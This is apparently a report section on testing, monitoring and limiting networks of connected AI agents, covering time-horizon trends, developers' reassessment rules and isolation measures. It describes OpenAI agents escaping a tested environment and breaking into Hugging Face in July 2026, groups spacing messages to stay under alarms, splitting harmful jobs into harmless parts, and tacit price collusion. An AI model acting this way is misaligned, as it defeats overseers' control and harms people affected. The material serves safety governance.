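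The choice of tasks excludes much of the work that suits teams. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. This makes sense for measuring how well a model sustains a single line of work. But a thousand agents could finish the whole set in the time one agent needs for a single problem, and the time horizon would still be one hour.

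METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve collaboration. So we can't tell from the trend whether agents with a horizon of several months could run such a project together. Horizons also vary between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. A network that sent each part of a job to the best available agent might gain a lot on mixed work without changing the software trend.

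Other trend lines have the same limitation. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that time horizons on machine-learning problems double every 4.8 months, and it lists one model per row. If a new way of connecting agents doubled what teams of them could do, these trend lines might not change until a developer built the same ability into a single model.

### A step or a steeper slope

A one-time gain moves the trend line up without changing its slope. If connection also speeds up AI research, the slope changes, which matters more in the long run. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete is already growing tenfold a year. One kind of connection immediately multiplies that length by ten, while another has no immediate effect but doubles the pace of progress. After a year, both lead to the same capability. After two years, AI with the second kind can complete tasks ten times as long as AI with the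 first.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how AI could speed up its own development. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Better teamwork would help at the first stage by getting more useful labour from the same number of copies. At the second stage, there may not be enough computing power for the extra labour to run its experiments. Davidson points out that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without reaching this limit, but thinks the limit could still appear later.

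The trend must already include some of this effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. To the extent that these AIs work in teams, a forecaster who adds a separate bonus for connection would count part of its effect twice.

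Small changes in slope can outweigh any of the gains in the conversion table. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would need 18 months to grow 32-fold and would never become infinite. But if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together would take only

$$\frac{3.6}{1-0.9}=36\text{ months}.$$

If each took 5% less time, they would take 72 months. METR notes that in one forecasting model, by the AI Futures Project, changing an assumption of this kind can move the date of the first fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

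Connection is one possible reason for such an acceleration. A person completes a year-long project by doing a series of short tasks, deciding what to do next and remembering what matters. A team of agents that could do all of this reliably might be able to complete projects of any length, even if each agent could work for only a day. METR's trend and the experiments on fixed budgets cannot show how close today's teams are to doing this, because none of them tests teams on projects that last for months.

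## When to test connected systems, and how to limit them

Developers test a model in their own harness before release, and other people later add memory, tools and more agents. Under the leading developers' published rules, a new or improved model usually leads to a new risk assessment, but a new connection between existing models often doesn't. Connecting systems in stages and testing at each stage would close much of this gap. It would also slow useful work, and somebody would have to take responsibility for networks that no single company controls.

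### How a test goes out of date

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, with a web browser and a place to run code, and finds that it is below every danger threshold. In April, a software company puts the model in a harness with a memory store that 200 agents share. In May, a customer adds a database of technical documents, and in June another firm's agent connects to it through A2A. The model's weights haven't changed, but the March result no longer describes the system, and perhaps nobody knows about all of the changes.

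OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws, treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because harnesses keep improving. That is the right way to read such a test, but the test doesn't show how much more a connected system could do.

Testers have sometimes left out much simpler additions. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and testers keep the best (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability.

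### What prompts a new assessment

Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses a model when it releases one significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. New tools, memory or agent teams don't trigger an extra analysis, but the next scheduled report would cover them if Anthropic judged that they mattered. A merged model would be treated like any other once Anthropic released it. One rule does depend on how a model is used, and requires the Risk Report to cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

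Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company normally runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Here too, connecting an existing model to something new does not trigger an assessment. But Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kinds of harness and amount of computation that people will probably use. How well the test covers connected systems therefore depends on how well the company predicts what users will build.

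Merged models fit this framework awkwardly. Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, as is usual in a merge. It typically checks versions for added capability after a round of further training, so a merge, which involves no training, would not trigger the usual check. Before releasing a merge, the company would still have to decide whether it was a substantial modification.

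In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective computation (training computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Connecting existing models changes neither measure.

OpenAI's framework comes closer to treating connection as a trigger for reassessment. It covers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI reassesses a model's risks and updates its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting those risks. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. A new memory feature or agent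 team in ChatGPT could qualify, but it is less clear that the same system would if a customer built it outside OpenAI's products.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. This makes sense for a model in isolation, but OpenAI could overlook a network that has grown around the model.

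The same document covers California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under that law, OpenAI publishes its framework and reports on covered models, reports critical safety incidents, and reviews the framework at least once every 12 months. It promises to update reports after riskier integrations only for models subject to EU law. It may also run lighter tests whenever it believes a model's risks have changed, but does not commit to doing so.

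| Rules | What leads to a new assessment | New tools, memory or agent teams | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A report every 3–6 months; a significantly more capable or riskier model | Wait for the next report | Count as models once released |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A new model; a later version with material new capability | Not a trigger, but tests include likely harnesses | Usually count as versions of one model |
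| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | A weakened case for accepting the risk; a check every six months | A trigger if OpenAI's own integration materially raises risk | Not mentioned, but a material change in capability counts |
| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | A report on each covered model | No separate trigger | Not mentioned |

Some thresholds account for connections even where the triggers don't. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the highest cybersecurity threshold when equipped with tools, and the highest biological threshold when connected to tools and equipment. Anthropic would consider its AI research threshold met if progress ran at twice the rate expected without AI's help and automation had plausibly caused much of the increase. Google DeepMind expects any such acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, not from a model alone. Thresholds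 based on results include a team's gain whatever its source, but they can be met only after the gain has happened.

### Who would run the tests

In all these texts, the developer is responsible for testing its own models, and outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers models that could automate its research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on DeepMind's rules, criticises them for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

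Connected systems are also hard to test in practice because the developer and the customer each have only part of what a sound test needs. A developer can run a model with its safeguards reduced, as OpenAI does in its cybersecurity tests, to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. The customer who connected the model has the real harness, memory and partner agents, but the public version of the model would probably refuse much of a test for dangerous capabilities. Large customers could lend their harness to the developer, though many would hesitate to hand over private data.

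The law could give someone a stronger reason to test a group of connected agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare such a group to a corporation, which the law holds liable as a single entity even when many employees contributed to the harm. But agents that connect through an open standard may belong to twenty firms, none of which intended to build a group. Tomašev and colleagues would also require every agent in a market to carry an unforgeable identity tied to its legal owner. Investigators could then identify all twenty firms, but the firms would still need to agree on which of them should have run the test.

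### A team that fails where its members pass

Suppose testers have an agent try to break into a simulated company network, and they treat its model as dangerous if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. The task has three stages, and three agents from different companies are each good at one stage.

| | Finding a flaw | Exploiting it | Reaching the protected data | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
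| Agent A | 90% | 20% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Agent B | 20% | 90% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Agent C | 20% | 20% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Team, with perfect handovers | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Each agent alone is far below the threshold. A fourth company could connect them and assign each stage to the agent best at it. If one in ten handovers fails, the team succeeds 59% of the time ($0.9^3\times0.9^2$).

None of the rules above would clearly require a new test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would see no new model or version, and OpenAI would see no change to its own systems. Google DeepMind might have found the danger earlier if it had expected users to add such partners and tested for that.

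Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to allow for progress between assessments, but this margin might not be enough. The rise from 3.6% to 59% equals about 22 months of progress by the formula used earlier to convert success rates into time, and a margin of a few months would not cover it.

This example is deliberately extreme. The experimental gains converted with the same formula all came to less than a year, and three copies of agent A would gain nothing from dividing up the stages.

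Testers could have had a warning with little extra work by counting repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 3.6% chance of success, seven independent attempts have a 23% chance of at least one success, which is over the threshold even without connecting the systems. Recording the success rate at each stage would have been even more useful, because multiplying the best rate for each stage gives the 73% in the table. But developers would have to share these rates with each other, and the method works only for tasks whose stages someone has identified.

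### Choosing when to test

The simplest option is to test the largest configuration a developer plans. A set of tests that costs $20,000 with one agent would cost about $1 million with 50 agents, if each used as many tokens as the single agent. Testers would also need to try smaller teams, because the largest team isn't always the most capable and some teams did best with about four agents. They would still miss unplanned connections.

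A developer could instead connect agents in stages, doubling the size of the network after each test. Going from one agent to 1,024 takes ten doublings, and the ten tests together use only about twice as many agents as a single test of the full network. If a jump occurred between 64 and 128 agents, testers would find it before anyone built a larger network. Developers can add other links in stages too. For example, they might first let an agent read a shared store, and only later let it write to the store. Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend starting agent markets with narrow, controllable uses.

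Staging takes time, ten weeks in this example if each test lasts a week. It can also miss gains that build up slowly. The agents in the July 2026 incident developed their tools and conventions over days, so an hour-long test at each stage would have shown little of what they could do.

Retesting after changes to the harness would catch some of these later gains, such as those from new discussion rules in the hidden-profile experiments. But some companies change their harnesses every week and can't repeat every test each time. Developers could use a short test to decide whether a full one is necessary. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already allow this for updated models. The short test would have to include team tasks, because single-agent tests can miss large differences in how well models work together.

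Testing on a fixed schedule is easier to organise but leaves long gaps. In 2024, Anthropic went from testing every three months to every six, partly to avoid rushed work. At the current pace, the length of the tasks models can complete roughly triples in six months, and customers can add connections in far less time.

Short retests combined with staged connection look like the best approach where one company controls the whole system. For a network that spans many companies, monitoring it in use may be the only realistic option. Monitoring can reveal connections that nobody planned, but only after people have started to rely on them. It is also expensive, and each company may see only its own part of the network.

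The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) allows for both approaches. Its companion report on agents lists "Multi-Agent Stability" as a principle for testing and deployment, and "Runtime Assurance" as one for operation.

### Signs that a group has become more capable

A company could check whether a group of agents can solve tasks that no member can solve alone. It would take a sample of the jobs the group has completed and have one agent attempt them with the same tools and total budget as the group.

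Tomašev and colleagues would also track how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and look for sudden rises in problem-solving across the network. Such a rise would concern them most if the group was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Because the change might be continuous, they suggest tracking the rate of growth as well as setting a fixed alarm level.

These signs need to be read together. In July 2026, messages between OpenAI's agents multiplied within hours while their test scores did not improve, so a monitor that tracked only scores would have missed the group. The 50 Minecraft agents messaged each other constantly but achieved very little, so tracking only messages would have raised a false alarm.

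It is also hard to track which agents are in a group, because agents can disappear, restart, copy themselves or create others. Methods designed for human social networks therefore need adapting. An observer who followed individual agents in July could have lost sight of a project when one agent handed it to another. Tracking the project's files and task names might be more reliable.

A capable group might learn to stay just below a known alarm level, for instance by spacing out its messages. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the exact triggers to be secret and changeable, as in a financial audit. But then honest operators won't know exactly what to avoid either.

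### Why approving each agent does not settle how the group behaves

Agents that each do what their owners want can still cause harm together. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents can drift into collusion that an audit of any one of them would not reveal. Their argument is mainly theoretical, but they cite market simulations in which agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to.

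Suppose two shops let agents set their prices, and each agent's job is to maximise its own shop's profit. At the high price, each shop earns 10 a week. A shop that cuts its price earns 15 in the first week, but then the other matches the cut and each earns 4 a week. After three weeks, the shop that cut its price has earned 23, when it would have earned 30 at the high price. Two agents that work this out will keep prices high without exchanging messages. Customers will pay too much, but an inspector who examines either agent on its own will find it following its instructions.

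A group of agents can also divide a harmful job into parts that look harmless. One agent might refuse to work out when a private individual's house will be empty, but three agents that separately look up the person's address, work schedule and holiday booking may each see nothing wrong.

Agents may also accept instructions from each other too easily. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. Merged models need separate approval because a merge can keep a narrow harmful behaviour while appearing normal on general questions.

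### Limits on connection

Tomašev and colleagues propose running agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Complete insulation would protect best, but they consider it unrealistic for an economy, so they would have operators define, monitor and control every channel in and out. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing freely, and people would check actions such as payments before those actions take effect.

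Barriers can also divide the network internally. An agent that runs code might have to request data through a slow, monitored gateway instead of calling another agent directly. In the three-agent example, such a barrier between finding flaws and exploiting them could stop the agents from working as a single system. But whoever places the barrier must first know which skills are dangerous in combination.

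When people can read the messages between agents, investigators can trace a harmful result back through the agents that contributed to it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a log that agents can add to but not alter. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. The log should also record tool calls and the state of the environment, because agents can communicate by leaving files or changing prices. The log would be much less useful for agents that exchange internal activations, which people can't read.

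Operators can separate the right to read shared memory from the right to write to it. Under the proposal, each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and databases it can use. An operator might let 50 agents read a store but only two reviewers add to it, so that one agent's mistake doesn't immediately reach the others. This would slow the agents down, because they would have to wait for a review before building on each other's breakthroughs. The teams that did so well in puzzle games could do this while they were still playing.

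Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents for cluttering a shared store. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for a new, verifiable fact. This would make the store easier to search, but it wouldn't keep out a new falsehood unless somebody checked the entry. It could also discourage agents from confirming each other's results, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that some redundancy can be desirable.

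If activity rises suddenly, automatic circuit breakers could slow the busiest agents or, in an emergency, pause most of the network. Stopping one agent achieves little if it has already handed its work to others, so operators also need a record of every task it has passed on.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network with such controls might be easier to govern than a single very capable model, because overseers can regulate exchanges between agents more easily than they can inspect a model's internal reasoning. This is plausible for a market with one operator, but much less so for agents that meet over the open internet, where no one can require them to use the monitored channels.

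### What OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI has since applied several of these limits to its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

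It introduced stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and designed its network so that breaking into one such program is not enough to reach the internet. It also removed potentially vulnerable services that many workloads shared. The July agents had used this kind of service to communicate.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of all tool use by its Astra models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

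OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. July's message board gained about 18 agents an hour at first, so responding within an hour would have caught the group while it was small.

OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, stay within their permissions on long jobs, and stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. It is setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In the long term, it aims to have software shut down the most serious cases automatically.

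OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

When OpenAI repeated the cybersecurity benchmark with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Testing a model in one harness can therefore lead to badly wrong predictions about how it will behave in another.

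### What isolation costs, and how it can fail

Isolating connected agents prevents some of the work that makes them useful. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let something dangerous out.

OpenAI said its new rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, it still had to move a significant number of jobs involving Astra to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first, so the rules had apparently delayed some safety research too.

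A company that accepts these costs may also lose business to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues hope safety certificates could let careful operators charge more. Anthropic won't commit to following all of its own recommendations for the industry unless other developers follow them too, and it cites a similar problem of competition as one reason.

People can't check everything that passes through a gateway, either. The 50 agents in Minecraft sent about 5,900 messages in three hours. At ten seconds per message, reading them all would take more than 16 hours, so six people would have to read continuously to keep up. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

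Isolation can also fail without the right people noticing. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had tested and validated. One OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant.

Testers could check for such leaks by giving two supposedly separate agents half of the same problem each, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did in their arithmetic experiment. If both agents succeeded, that would be strong evidence of a hidden channel. Failure would be much weaker evidence that no channel exists, because agents don't always check a channel that is open to them.
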